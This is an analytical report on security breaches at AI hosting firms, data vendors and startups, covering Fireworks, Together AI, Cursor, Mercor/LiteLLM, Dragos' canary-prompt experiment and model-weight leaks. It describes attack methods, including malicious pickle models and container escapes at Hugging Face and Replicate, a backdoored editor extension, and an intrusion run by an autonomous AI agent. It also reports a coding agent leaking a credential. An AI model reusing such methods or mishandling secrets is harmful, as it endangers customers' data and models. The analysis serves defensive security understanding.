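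Responsibility for security failures is especially hard to assign at Lovable, a startup whose AI builds apps from plain-language descriptions, because the platform writes the code and many of its users can't read it. Lovable is plainly responsible if its own servers show one customer another customer's data, while a user who pastes a secret key into a public page is mostly responsible for that leak. An app may also have an open database because the generated code never restricted access. The user published that app, but someone who can't program had little chance of spotting the problem, so most of the blame seems to belong to the platform. Even a large scan of apps built on Lovable mixes these cases together, and unless the researchers separate them, the share of faulty apps doesn't measure how well Lovable protects what it holds.

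### From a leaked key to a theft

Wiz's search showed that outsiders could have found working keys at about thirty companies, but it did not show whether any had used them. A leak becomes a breach only if someone finds the key while it still works and uses it to take something, as happened at Together AI, a hosting firm.

Together AI notified customers of the prompt leak on 21 November in *Security event* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly on four days in June and July 2026, and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face. One of its AI coding agents then committed a credential for that repository to a public one on GitHub. Together AI's automated scanner detected the credential, and the company reverted the commit, but an intruder had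 already obtained the credential and used it to download the samples.

The intruder then searched the prompts for credentials to other services and tested whether they worked. Customers or their software evidently paste keys into prompts, so one leaked credential at a host can expose many more. Five of the credentials the intruder tried were decoys planted by the security firm Dragos. Together AI hasn't established whether any of the others were real. The company says it has no reason to believe the intruder passed the data on, and that it understands the samples have since been deleted.

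Together AI was already running the kind of scanner that Wiz recommends, but it caught the problem too late. The company now checks every proposed code change for credentials and is moving to keys that expire quickly or give very little access. The new keys are probably the more useful change, since they help even when the scanner misses something.

The five decoys came from an experiment that gives better evidence of actual theft than any search of public code can. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos put decoy credentials into two million prompts and sent them to AI services. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), Dragos sent the prompts between July and November 2026, and each carried its own bait, such as a real key to an empty Amazon cloud account with full logging. Nobody had a legitimate reason to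 use these keys, so any attempt to use one meant that someone had read the prompt containing it.

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers. In the largest case, they took every decoy key, a couple of hundred in all, that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. They tested some of the stolen keys within hours, looked for stored files and further secrets, and tried to switch on AI models in the decoy accounts. The earliest theft was in mid-July. None of the three providers knew of the intrusions until Dragos told them.

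Dragos hasn't named the three, and the fact that Together AI's intruder tried some of the decoys isn't enough to conclude that the company is one of them. Some leaks in the experiment happened without a break-in, because some sellers on an open marketplace for AI computing logged and read the prompts they received. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos later identified the Chinese developer MiniMax as a company whose cloud systems had exposed users' confidential data to unidentified parties.

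Three is a minimum, because Dragos could only detect thieves who took the bait. An intruder who copied weights and ignored the prompts would have gone undetected. The experiment also doesn't give a failure rate, which would require knowing how many providers were behind the services it tested. That number is hard to determine because several hundred of the roughly 2,000 prompt routes Dragos traced passed through a system it couldn't identify. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to outside providers, responded by dropping three providers. OpenRouter hasn't said whether they were the same three.

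### Are AI startups worse than other companies?

The *Exposure Report* doesn't show whether AI startups are unusually insecure, because it has no comparison group. Someone would need to run Wiz's search, at the same depth, on software companies of similar age and size that don't make AI. If that search found leaks at 60% of those companies, the AI firms would look ordinary, but they would look much worse than their peers if the figure were 20%. The report's only related evidence is that the mix of leaked secrets resembled what Wiz had found in an earlier, more general search, which doesn't indicate how often companies leak them.

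Leaks are common elsewhere too. *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year. That figure counts secrets across the whole site, so it can't be compared with a share of companies. The same entry links code written with AI assistance to a doubled rate of leaks. AI startups might therefore do worse than most firms, since they presumably use coding assistants more, but other companies are catching up in their use of these tools. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, describes agents posting internal images, including billing records, from more than 300 organisations.

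Open databases aren't unique to AI firms either. Harry, the researcher who found the Chat & Ask AI messages, built a tool to look for the same weakness in other apps. Hackread reports that 103 of the 200 iOS apps he tested had it. That is just over half, not far below Wiz's figure, but the two figures measure different mistakes, and there is no reason to think the 200 apps were a representative sample. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *European cloud giant Nextcloud exposes staff and clients in major data breach* that Nextcloud, an established software company that markets itself partly on keeping data under the customer's control, exposed 367,000 records through a misconfigured database in July 2026.

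The main breach surveys do not measure security at AI firms specifically. IBM's 2025 survey found that 13% of organisations had reported AI-related breaches, and that 97% of those lacked proper controls on access to their AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?*. The survey covered organisations of all kinds, most of which presumably use AI rather than make it. Its 13% is not comparable with Wiz's 65%, because it counts breaches that organisations knew about, while Wiz counted keys that an outsider found. The Dragos experiment is a reason to distrust any survey of this type, because three companies with intruders in their systems would all have answered that they had none.

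The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says about 30% of breaches in 2025 came through third parties, double the share two years earlier. This is a reason to worry about vendors in general, but the figure isn't specific to young AI vendors.

### Who goes looking

Researchers' choice of targets also skews the evidence. Wiz says it examined DeepSeek because the company was attracting attention. An accounting-software firm with the same open database might have gone unnoticed for years, or had its leak reported to only a few hundred readers. The AI 50 is a list of successful companies, including Anthropic, which is not a typical young vendor. These companies have more staff and code than an ordinary startup, which gives them more chances to leak something, but they can also afford better security. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 65% figure could be too high or too low for a 150-person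 data vendor.

Most of those who look for these failures also sell security products or services. *Secrets Found. Owners Identified. Issues Fixed* (Sukonik and Ghalleb, 2025) promotes a Wiz product that finds exposed secrets, and the first recommendation in the *Exposure Report* is that companies start scanning for secrets immediately. Dragos sells security monitoring. If Wiz had found leaks at only three of the 50 companies, it might well not have published the result.

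This is a good reason to doubt that the published studies are typical, but it gives little reason to doubt the individual findings. DeepSeek closed its database, LangChain and ElevenLabs replaced or fixed their keys, and Together AI confirmed that its intruder had tried the Dragos decoys. A security company that invented a leak at a named firm would also risk legal action. The anonymous cases call for a little more caution, including the token for 1,000 private models, which is the case most relevant to the theft of weights.

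There is also a bias in the other direction, because Wiz searched only one website. It didn't test whether companies had open databases, laptops full of customer data or former contractors who could still log in. Some of the companies with no leaked secret must have had other problems, so the share with at least one basic failure is probably higher than 65%.

Whether AI firms are worse than other companies matters less to the argument about a security floor than to the decision about whom the floor should cover. If at least thirty of the most prominent and best-funded AI companies had publicly exposed live credentials, their customers' contracts didn't prevent it, even if every other software company is just as careless. But if young AI firms fail about as often as other young software firms, a rule for AI vendors alone has to be justified by what those vendors hold, and the exposures that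 researchers have documented so far consist mostly of chats, prompts and keys.

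## Can a breach at a hosting firm expose model weights?

A breach at a hosting firm can expose model weights, and one at Fireworks in October 2026 apparently did, though the company has acknowledged only that intruders reached "incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Fireworks hasn't said whose models they were, how much of each the intruders could see, or whether they downloaded anything. Its customers have given much more detail, but they mostly describe losing records of coding sessions, chat transcripts and images of driver's licences rather than models.

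### Two break-ins at Fireworks

On 6 October Fireworks discovered that an outsider was using its internal credentials. The Chinese technology site DoNews (2026) dates the company's first bulletin to 9 October. According to David's summary of that bulletin, the intruder had reached environment variables in customers' evaluation jobs, which are automated tests of a model. Environment variables are settings that a job reads when it starts, and customers had stored keys and tokens there as secrets. The intruder reached these secrets in a limited number of accounts, but Fireworks had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the prompts and answers that pass through a running model).

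A month later, on 9 November, Fireworks published an update with worse news. It had hired Unit 42, an investigation team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) lists the affected data as account and billing information and, for some accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete models. Payment card numbers were safe because Fireworks doesn't store them. DoNews adds that the intruders could see the names and descriptions of customers' stored resources. Though less sensitive than weights, these details would help a thief choose which models to target.

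The update also disclosed a second break-in. On 23 October criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The next day they went through the provider to reach those machines and ran their own job, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks hasn't said what the job did. It detected the intrusion the same day, according to DoNews, and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cites an unnamed person who said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

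The hosting firm may have been honest in its first bulletin. Three days into an investigation, "no evidence" mostly reflects how far the investigators have got. But a customer who read the bulletin could reasonably have left datasets and half-trained models where they were. That delay matters more for weights than for keys, because the owner of a stolen key can cancel it, even a month late, but a copied model can't be cancelled.

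Reports also disagree about which break-in reached the models. Bloomberg says it was the one in early October, which involved stolen credentials, and David describes the update in much the same way. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, says it was the 24 October break-in to the development machines. If Bloomberg is right, stolen internal credentials were enough for an outsider to reach a customer's model. If Cornelißen is right, someone had put customers' models on research machines run by another company, creating the kind of extra, less secure copies that RAND warned about. Bloomberg's version seems somewhat more likely, but only Fireworks can confirm which is correct.

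Lack of time explains weak security at Fireworks better than lack of money does. Investors valued the company at $17.5 billion in July 2026, it had more than 10,000 customers, and by November it was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, according to Bloomberg. Fireworks (2026) said in its July funding announcement that annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, five times the figure a year earlier. A company this size needs 24 security staff to meet RAND's SL3 benchmark. Even at $500,000 a year each, they would cost $12 million, a little over 1% of revenue, though much of that revenue presumably goes on computing. Finding two dozen experienced people and rebuilding systems around their advice is slow, and the business they have to protect may be several times larger by the time they finish.

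### What an "incomplete model" could be

Fireworks hasn't defined the phrase. It might mean checkpoints from unfinished training runs, and late checkpoints may be nearly as good as the final model.

A breach might also expose only some of the files that make up a model. Developers normally split a large model across many files, each holding a few of its layers, and a model with missing layers is useless by itself. If the model is a fine-tune of a public one, though, the thief could fill the gaps with the matching layers from the public version and might get a partly tuned model that works tolerably well.

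The files may also have been quite small, if they were LoRA adapters. For a table of numbers W in the base model, with d rows and d columns, an adapter stores two thin tables, B (d by r) and A (r by d). The tuned model then uses W + BA in place of W. The adapter stores 2dr numbers, while a full replacement for W would have d². If d is 8,192 and r is 16, the adapter has about 262,000 numbers and the full replacement has about 67 million, which is 256 times as many.

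A cap on outgoing data, one of the strongest protections for frontier weights, would do much less for the smaller fine-tunes that make up most of a host's business. Under RAND's example of an SL3 cap, stealing a trillion-parameter model would take more than a century, while stealing a 100-megabyte adapter would take about ten days.

Fireworks describes that business as customising open models on customers' own data, so the incomplete models were probably partly trained versions of models anyone can download. Their weights would matter to few people besides the customer who paid for them and its competitors. But models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, so someone who steals a model tuned on private contracts or support emails may be able to extract some of that text without ever accessing the dataset.

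### How far the keys reached

Cursor has given the fullest account of its losses of any Fireworks customer. Its *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, describes how an attacker used a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks to copy agent traces from a read-only storage bucket. Most of the traces dated from 2025, and all came from sessions in which users hadn't switched on Privacy Mode. Cursor therefore had permission to train on them, which makes this a theft of training data.

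A few of the traces contained credentials that should have been redacted. This exposed API credentials for fewer than 0.01% of customers, but a few working credentials were enough to get the attacker into some of the online tools that Cursor uses. The attacker took archived source code, support emails, summaries of coding conversations and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the cache that supplies add-ons to Cursor's editor.

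According to Cursor's *Security notice*, posted that day, the altered extension sent details of the user's machine to the attacker, added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could enter. The last step failed on most machines because it generally required administrator rights the extension didn't have. The extension was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users received it. Those users had no reason to know that their security depended on a bucket of old training records shared with a host.

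Cursor doesn't list model weights among what the attacker took. But while training Composer 2, it had sent updated weights to Fireworks through ordinary cloud storage. The stolen key gave access to a storage bucket of traces. A similar key to the storage that held the weights would have let the attacker copy a valuable closed model without needing any more skill. Cursor hasn't said whether it deliberately kept the weights separate from the traces.

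It also hasn't said when the attacker copied the traces. Cursor deactivated the key after its own monitoring detected unauthorised activity, and said on 13 November that its investigation was two weeks old. If the key still worked in late October, it had stayed active for about three weeks after the discovery of the first break-in.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) describes how Notion learned of its losses in stages. On 2 November, Fireworks reported that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had at Fireworks a day later. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have reached customer data. On 8 November, 15 days after the later of the two break-ins, it confirmed the final dataset, which included transcripts of users' chats with Notion AI.

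The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and most of those had transcripts with no label showing who wrote them. But people put names and passwords in chats, and Notion advised affected customers to replace any credentials they had pasted in.

Fireworks should not have had those transcripts. Notion writes on its help page, quoted by Cornelißen, that Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, but that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". According to DoNews, Fireworks maintains that its inference service stores nothing by default and that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or outputs. Both statements could be true if the chats went through a different product, possibly batch inference, which processes large files of prompts together. Notion used Fireworks to sort chats into categories as well as to run models live, and Fireworks suspended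 batch inference after the breach, but neither company has confirmed this explanation. Either way, Notion was wrong about what its host held, and a customer who assumes that a host has deleted the customer's old checkpoints could likewise be wrong.

Uber had the most people affected by the breach. The first three states to publish figures reported 7,870 affected drivers. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) gives a national total of 149,346, based on later filings. The intruder took licence images, names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. Uber had found no misuse of the data by 10 November, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026).

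The stolen personal data may also have been training data. Fireworks names Uber among the companies that train custom models on its platform, and an engineer building or testing a model that reads licences would collect licence images paired with the text extracted from them. Uber hasn't confirmed that it used the stolen data for this.

The intruder opened Uber's data on 7 October, the day after Fireworks found the misuse and began to contain it. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut the connection. Uber had set up alerts for that environment, but none went off. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) reports that, according to a court complaint, Uber's explanation was that Fireworks' systems had accepted the credentials and the data moved along routes that Fireworks allowed. A theft of weights could go unnoticed for the same reason. Hosts move huge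 model files between machines all day, so if an intruder with a valid credential copied one, it could look routine.

A former Uber driver filed a proposed class action against Fireworks on 17 November, alleging that the company failed to take reasonable precautions. He had given Uber his licence to prove his identity and may never have heard of Fireworks.

### One attacker or several?

David points out that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three incidents. Still, each customer traces its losses to Fireworks, and the customers' incidents came after the credential theft, which could suggest a single campaign.

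Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that practises LLMjacking, which means stealing access to paid AI models to use or resell it. Bot Mutiny applies this explanation to both break-ins, but notes that it is the company's own claim. Bloomberg reports that Fireworks linked the group to the early October incident and didn't say who was responsible for the later one. Fireworks also hasn't explained how anyone obtained its internal credentials.

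The attackers' behaviour is inconclusive. A reseller of model access has no obvious use for 149,346 people's licence details. A backdoor on programmers' computers makes more sense, because those computers hold many keys. Different criminals could also have used the same stolen credentials, since Greig reports that Google found some groups in this trade specialise in breaking in and then hand over to others.

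The number of attackers matters in judging whether the weights were copied, because a reseller who only wants to run models at a victim's expense has little reason to copy them. If one such group carried out the whole attack, it may have come across the incomplete models and ignored them. But if the credentials were sold, one of the buyers may have wanted those files specifically.

### Earlier leaks of weights and private models

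Outsiders got model weights in some earlier incidents called "leaks." In others, they could only query a model, or they could have copied weights but aren't known to have done so.

| Case | Where the weakness was | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | The model's owner | Full copies of the weights |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer with early access | A compressed copy of the weights |
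| Hugging Face and Replicate flaws, 2024 | The hosts | A route to private models, with no known theft |
| xAI key, 2025 | The model's owner | The ability to query private models |
| Token found by Wiz, 2025 | The models' owner | Access to about 1,000 private models, with no reported theft |
| Fireworks, 2026 | The host | Access to incomplete models, with copying unconfirmed |

NovelAI sells a subscription service for writing stories and generating anime-style pictures. In October 2022, within days of the launch of its image generator, an intruder broke into its code repositories, and the model's weights were soon circulating on file-sharing networks. The model was a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public, so the thief gained only NovelAI's additions, though these were valuable to people who wanted anime pictures. Hobbyists ran the stolen model at home without paying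 and blended it into many other models. NovelAI lost its exclusive product but stayed in business and trained better models, and the theft did little harm to anyone else.

The Mistral leak came from a customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and some people who tried it thought it came surprisingly close to GPT-4, then the leading model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built by further training Meta's Llama 2. The copy was quantised, meaning its numbers were stored at lower precision, which saves space but reduces quality somewhat. It also carried a watermark, which may help an owner trace a leak but can't reverse it.

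Miqu was more valuable to a general user than NovelAI's model because no free model at the time was as good. That advantage ended less than three months later, in April 2024, when Meta released Llama 3, a stronger model that anyone could download. Mensch's relaxed response, which included a joking request for attribution, suggests that Mistral already thought the model had lost much of its value.

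An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a working key in public code on GitHub. In 2025, GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok and some that appeared to be tuned for SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian warned the employee at the beginning of March, but the key still worked at the end of April. No one has shown that any weights were copied.

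Whoever used that key could send prompts to the models and read the answers. The owner can stop this unauthorised use by cancelling the key. But in two months, an outsider could have collected enough answers to train an imitation, or put questions about rockets to a model tuned on SpaceX's internal documents. For fine-tunes like these, the answers may be more valuable to an outsider than the weights.

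### Flaws that crossed between customers

The break-ins at Fireworks relied on credentials and a supplier's machines. In 2024, Wiz demonstrated another method by becoming a customer of two hosting firms and attacking them from inside.

Wiz targeted the Hugging Face service that runs models people upload. Many models were then stored in pickle, a Python file format that can include instructions the computer carries out when it loads the file. Wiz hid such instructions in a model, uploaded it and asked the service to run it. This gave the researchers control of a container on a machine in a cluster that served many customers. From there they obtained the machine's cloud identity, which had more privileges than the container, and used it to collect more credentials. Wiz concluded that an attacker could then have reached other customers' private models.

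At Replicate, which also runs models for customers, Wiz researchers uploaded a container, a package holding a model and the software it needs. The code inside gave them full control of that container, which shared a network connection with a central queue that passed requests to every customer's models. They could interfere with the queue by inserting their own commands into that connection. A criminal could have read or altered other customers' prompts and results, and Wiz warned that private models were at risk too.

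Wiz didn't report that anyone else had exploited the flaws, and both companies fixed them before it published its findings. The experiments show that a breach at a hosting firm can expose model weights, though not what the private models were worth, because nothing was stolen. These hosts sell the service of running customers' code, so if the isolation between customers fails, one customer's upload can lead to another's weights without a leaked password. Renting dedicated machines removes much of this risk, but not the risk of a stolen credential.

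Hugging Face suffered an actual intrusion two years later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 attack on its production systems that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The attack reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with public models and was still checking whether customers' data was affected. Checking for tampering matters for public models, which thousands of people may download and run, but it can't rule out theft of a private model, because a thief can copy the file without changing it.

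### What the thefts were worth

A stolen model is worth roughly the difference between what it can do and what the best free model can do, minus the cost of running it. The value of NovelAI's and Mistral's weights fell quickly because public models improved. A typical fine-tune stolen from a host loses value in the same way, and it has fewer uses to begin with.

The victim can lose much more than the thief gains. A startup might spend months collecting examples to fine-tune a model, and its investors may be paying mainly for the resulting lead. A rival that obtained the weights of Composer 2, for example, would skip all the training that Cursor added. Such a theft would be a serious commercial crime, but it would give dangerous actors little new capability if similar coding models were already available.

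The theft of closed frontier weights could harm many outsiders. These weights also stay worth stealing for longer, because a thief can use the model for purposes that the developer's own service would refuse. Half of a frontier model's files might be of little use, but a late checkpoint from an unfinished training run could be almost as dangerous as the released version. If Fireworks had been training a closed frontier model in October 2026, the phrase "incomplete models" would have been alarming.

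### Have closed frontier weights been taken from a vendor?

No public case shows a breach at a hosting firm exposing model weights. The closest case is that of Mistral, a leading developer that lost control of unreleased weights through an outside company. But that company was a customer, not a hosting firm, and the model was an old one built on a public base model. Mensch said that Mistral had distributed it "quite openly".

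Closed frontier models reach customers mainly through their developers' own services and the largest cloud companies, so the typical young hosting firm has probably had few such weights to lose. The lack of recorded losses is therefore little evidence of how well it would guard them.

Known cases also overrepresent thefts in which the files were made public. The NovelAI and Miqu leaks came to light because somebody posted the files. A competitor or an intelligence service would keep quiet, and the owner might not notice because it would still have its own copy. Breach-notification laws don't fill this gap because they protect personal information. Uber had to tell state officials how many people's licences it had lost, so the exact figure, 149,346, is known. Fireworks has published no count of the models its intruders reached.

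Intruders can reach customers' models through credentials, shared machines or a supplier, and at Fireworks they apparently got at least part of the way. What they find depends on what customers have uploaded, so the evidence supports a narrower worry than the phrase "weights stolen from an AI host" suggests. If a host mostly holds adapters for public models, better control of keys would probably protect customers more than storage designed for frontier weights, since most of the damage at Cursor and Uber came through keys. If it accepts even one closed frontier model, the same mistakes would expose weights that nobody could make secret again. The October breaches would be much more informative if Fireworks said whether any of the incomplete models had a closed base.

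## Can a breach at a data vendor reveal how frontier models are trained?

A breach at a data vendor could reveal a real part of how developers train frontier models, though far from all of it. The vendor's files may show what a developer wants its next model to do, where the current one fails, and how graders decide that an answer is good. Vendors normally hold no weights, so a thief can't steal a working model from them. In March 2026 intruders broke into Mercor, one of the most valuable data vendors, and got contractors' personal data. It is still unclear how much training material they also got.

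### What a vendor learns from its customers

A developer that wants its model to get better at reviewing contracts might send a data vendor a 40-page guide, some sample answers and a request for 200 commercial lawyers. The guide describes the behaviour the developer wants, for example that the model should point out a missing liability cap even if the user didn't ask about one. If the developer also asks the lawyers to write only questions that the current model usually gets wrong, their questions will show where the model is weak.

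The format of the graders' work reveals something about the training method. If graders pick the better of two answers, the developer is probably training a reward model, a second model that predicts people's preferences. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the developer usually adjusts it so that the chance of a grader preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). An answer that scores two points higher should therefore be preferred about 88% of the time. The vendor sees the graders' choices but not the scores or the training that follows. A thief would need thousands of those choices to build a similar reward model.

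A rubric, or marking scheme, can be more useful to a thief. For a question about a contract, a lawyer might list ten things a good answer must mention, assign points to each, and deduct points for inventing a clause. The developer can have another model grade answers against the rubric, then train its main model to score higher. Anyone who steals both the question and the rubric gets a working part of the training process, because they can use them to train their own model the same way.

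The vendor also knows which developers are buying which skills. It may use code names for projects, but it has to match each name to a customer to send the bill. A rival could learn that a developer had hired 200 commercial lawyers months before the resulting product appeared. Some of this is already public, because vendors advertise for the people they need.

The vendor usually doesn't know whether any of its data improved the model. The developer chooses which examples to keep, mixes them with other data and sets the details of training. The vendor's records may look the same whether an experiment succeeded or failed.

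### Why know-how is harder to contain

RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights lists 44 attack vectors, compared with 38 in its earlier study of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, which add to the protection of weights. A developer first has to meet a suitable level for its weights, which can themselves reveal some of the methods used to develop them.

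Their definition of an insight includes data strategies, such as a new way to choose or clean training data, and methods for improving a model after its main training, but it excludes raw datasets. A vendor's grading guide would therefore probably count, while 10,000 graded answers would not, although someone with those answers could work out much of the guide.

The 40-page guide would be easy to steal because it takes up only about 100 kilobytes as plain text. Under RAND's example of an SL3 cap on outgoing data, someone could transfer it out in 15 minutes. Someone could also remember the important parts. Participants in the RAND workshop said that some of the most important ideas in AI could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The report found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

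A company can keep weights on a few servers, but every grader has to read the grading instructions. The workshop's experts rated attacks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. At a data vendor, the easiest attack may be to apply for a job. A rival's friend with a law degree could pass the screening and read the instructions. I suspect this makes vendors' instructions less secret than their customers would like, which reduces the extra harm from a breach. Still, a contractor sees only one or two projects, while an intruder in the vendor's systems might copy every customer's instructions.

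Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that gained six months of its rivals' progress from a breach could reach the same performance with about 40% less computing, because the amount needed would fall by a factor of 2^(6/8), or roughly 1.7. A real breach would yield far less, since no vendor's files contain six months of progress across all of AI.

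Frontier weights are useful immediately to anyone who can run them. A training method is useful to far fewer people, because applying it takes computers, data and skilled engineers. Those who have these can apply the method to each model they build afterwards, and a thief who lacks them can sell it to someone who has them. The method may be out of date within weeks or stay valuable for years.

### How the attackers reached Mercor

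Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to help train AI models. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025, and investors valued the company at $10 billion that October. The attack on Mercor began with third-party software.

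A hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used tool that scans software for security flaws. One of the projects that ran Trivy was LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to many companies' AI services. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, explain that their automated build system always fetched the current version of Trivy and ran it in the same environment as everything else. That environment also held long-lived publishing credentials, so the compromised scanner could read them.

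The attackers used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download shared code. They bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, so its source code on GitHub showed no sign of the malicious code. One version ran its hidden code when an application loaded part of the library, and the other ran it whenever Python started. The code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

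LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the start of the attack to 10:39 UTC on 24 March. The Next Web gives 27 March, probably because TeamPCP attacked a second package, the telephone software telnyx, that day. Datadog Security Labs lists both dates for the campaign.

Sources disagree more about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites an analysis that counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine, so its figures are probably the best. The difference didn't matter to customers who followed LiteLLM's advice, because its warning covered anyone who had installed the package up to 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload.

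The number of downloads can be much higher than the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may download a package hundreds of times a day. It does show how little time anyone had to react. PyPI received its first report after an hour and 19 minutes, and it estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were set to take the newest version automatically. Companies that had fixed, or "pinned", an older version were safe, as was LiteLLM's official container image, which also pinned its version.

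### What Mercor lost

On 31 March, TechCrunch reported that Mercor had confirmed it was affected by the attack, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026). Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected companies. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data and published samples.

Nearly three months later, Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) told affected experts that an intruder had accessed some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. The notice describes LiteLLM as a "code scanning tool", apparently confusing it with Trivy. It also says Mercor detected the activity quickly, though six days is a long time for an intruder with working credentials.

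| | Mercor's account | Claims by the attackers or in lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | No figure | From hundreds of gigabytes to about four terabytes |
| People affected | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 |
| Mercor's source code | Not mentioned | 939 gigabytes |
| Customers' information | "Very limited" impact | Samples that appeared to include Slack messages and internal tickets |

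The four-terabyte figure comes from Lapsus$, although The Next Web presents it as Mercor's own finding. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reports that the gang claimed hundreds of gigabytes. The larger figure is possible, but extortionists have an obvious reason to exaggerate. An intruder could have copied four terabytes in six days at about eight megabytes a second, which a fast home connection can manage.

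The two accounts of how many people the breach affected may not conflict. Forty thousand people are less than 1% of five million, so Mercor could truthfully call them a very limited subset. The breach would still be serious for those people, since the stolen data may have included their Social Security numbers, passports and recorded interviews.

Even if Lapsus$ was right about the total, we can infer little from it about training secrets. According to The Next Web's breakdown, about three of the four terabytes were video interviews and identity documents, and most of the rest was Mercor's own code. All of a developer's grading guides might fit in a few megabytes. The samples of Slack messages and tickets are more worrying, because people often discuss project instructions there. In *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026), Nolan mentions reports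 that customers' datasets and details of their secret projects had leaked, but describes these reports as unconfirmed.

Mercor (2026) attributes the limited effect on customers to many of them running the work on their own platforms. This is plausible, and it would have kept many rubrics and answers out of the intruder's reach. But other customers may not use their own platforms, and Mercor shared its detailed findings only with individual customers, so the public can't tell whether the "very limited" information was a list of project names or one developer's best grading guide.

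### How customers, contractors and investors responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor and investigated. A spokesperson confirmed this to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects running. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship after a security review.

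Meta knew better than any outsider what it had given Mercor, so its departure might suggest that it had lost something valuable. But leaving was probably easier for Meta than it would have been for OpenAI, because Meta had invested billions of dollars in Scale AI, a rival data vendor, in 2025. In June 2026 Mercor said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it over the previous few months. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab or meant only its remaining customers.

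A contractor filed the first class action on 1 April, and three weeks later the *Wall Street Journal* reported at least seven (Bindley, 2026). Some plaintiffs also object to how Mercor monitored contractors and used their interviews, and one suit names the compliance startup Delve. Mercor denies the allegations. It told affected experts that it had no evidence of fraud and offered them two years of credit monitoring.

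The breach doesn't seem to have put investors off. In *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026), Dina reports that by July the company was in early talks to raise funding at twice its October valuation. Mercor lost business from Meta, but it says its other large customers bought more from it within three months of the breach. If that is right, the threat of losing business is a weak deterrent to careless vendors.

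Mercor now checks all the outside software it depends on, changes its credentials regularly and has added round-the-clock monitoring. SL2 already requires round-the-clock monitoring, so if Mercor had nothing comparable before the breach, a company worth $10 billion lacked a basic safeguard.

### A restricted model and a leaked clue

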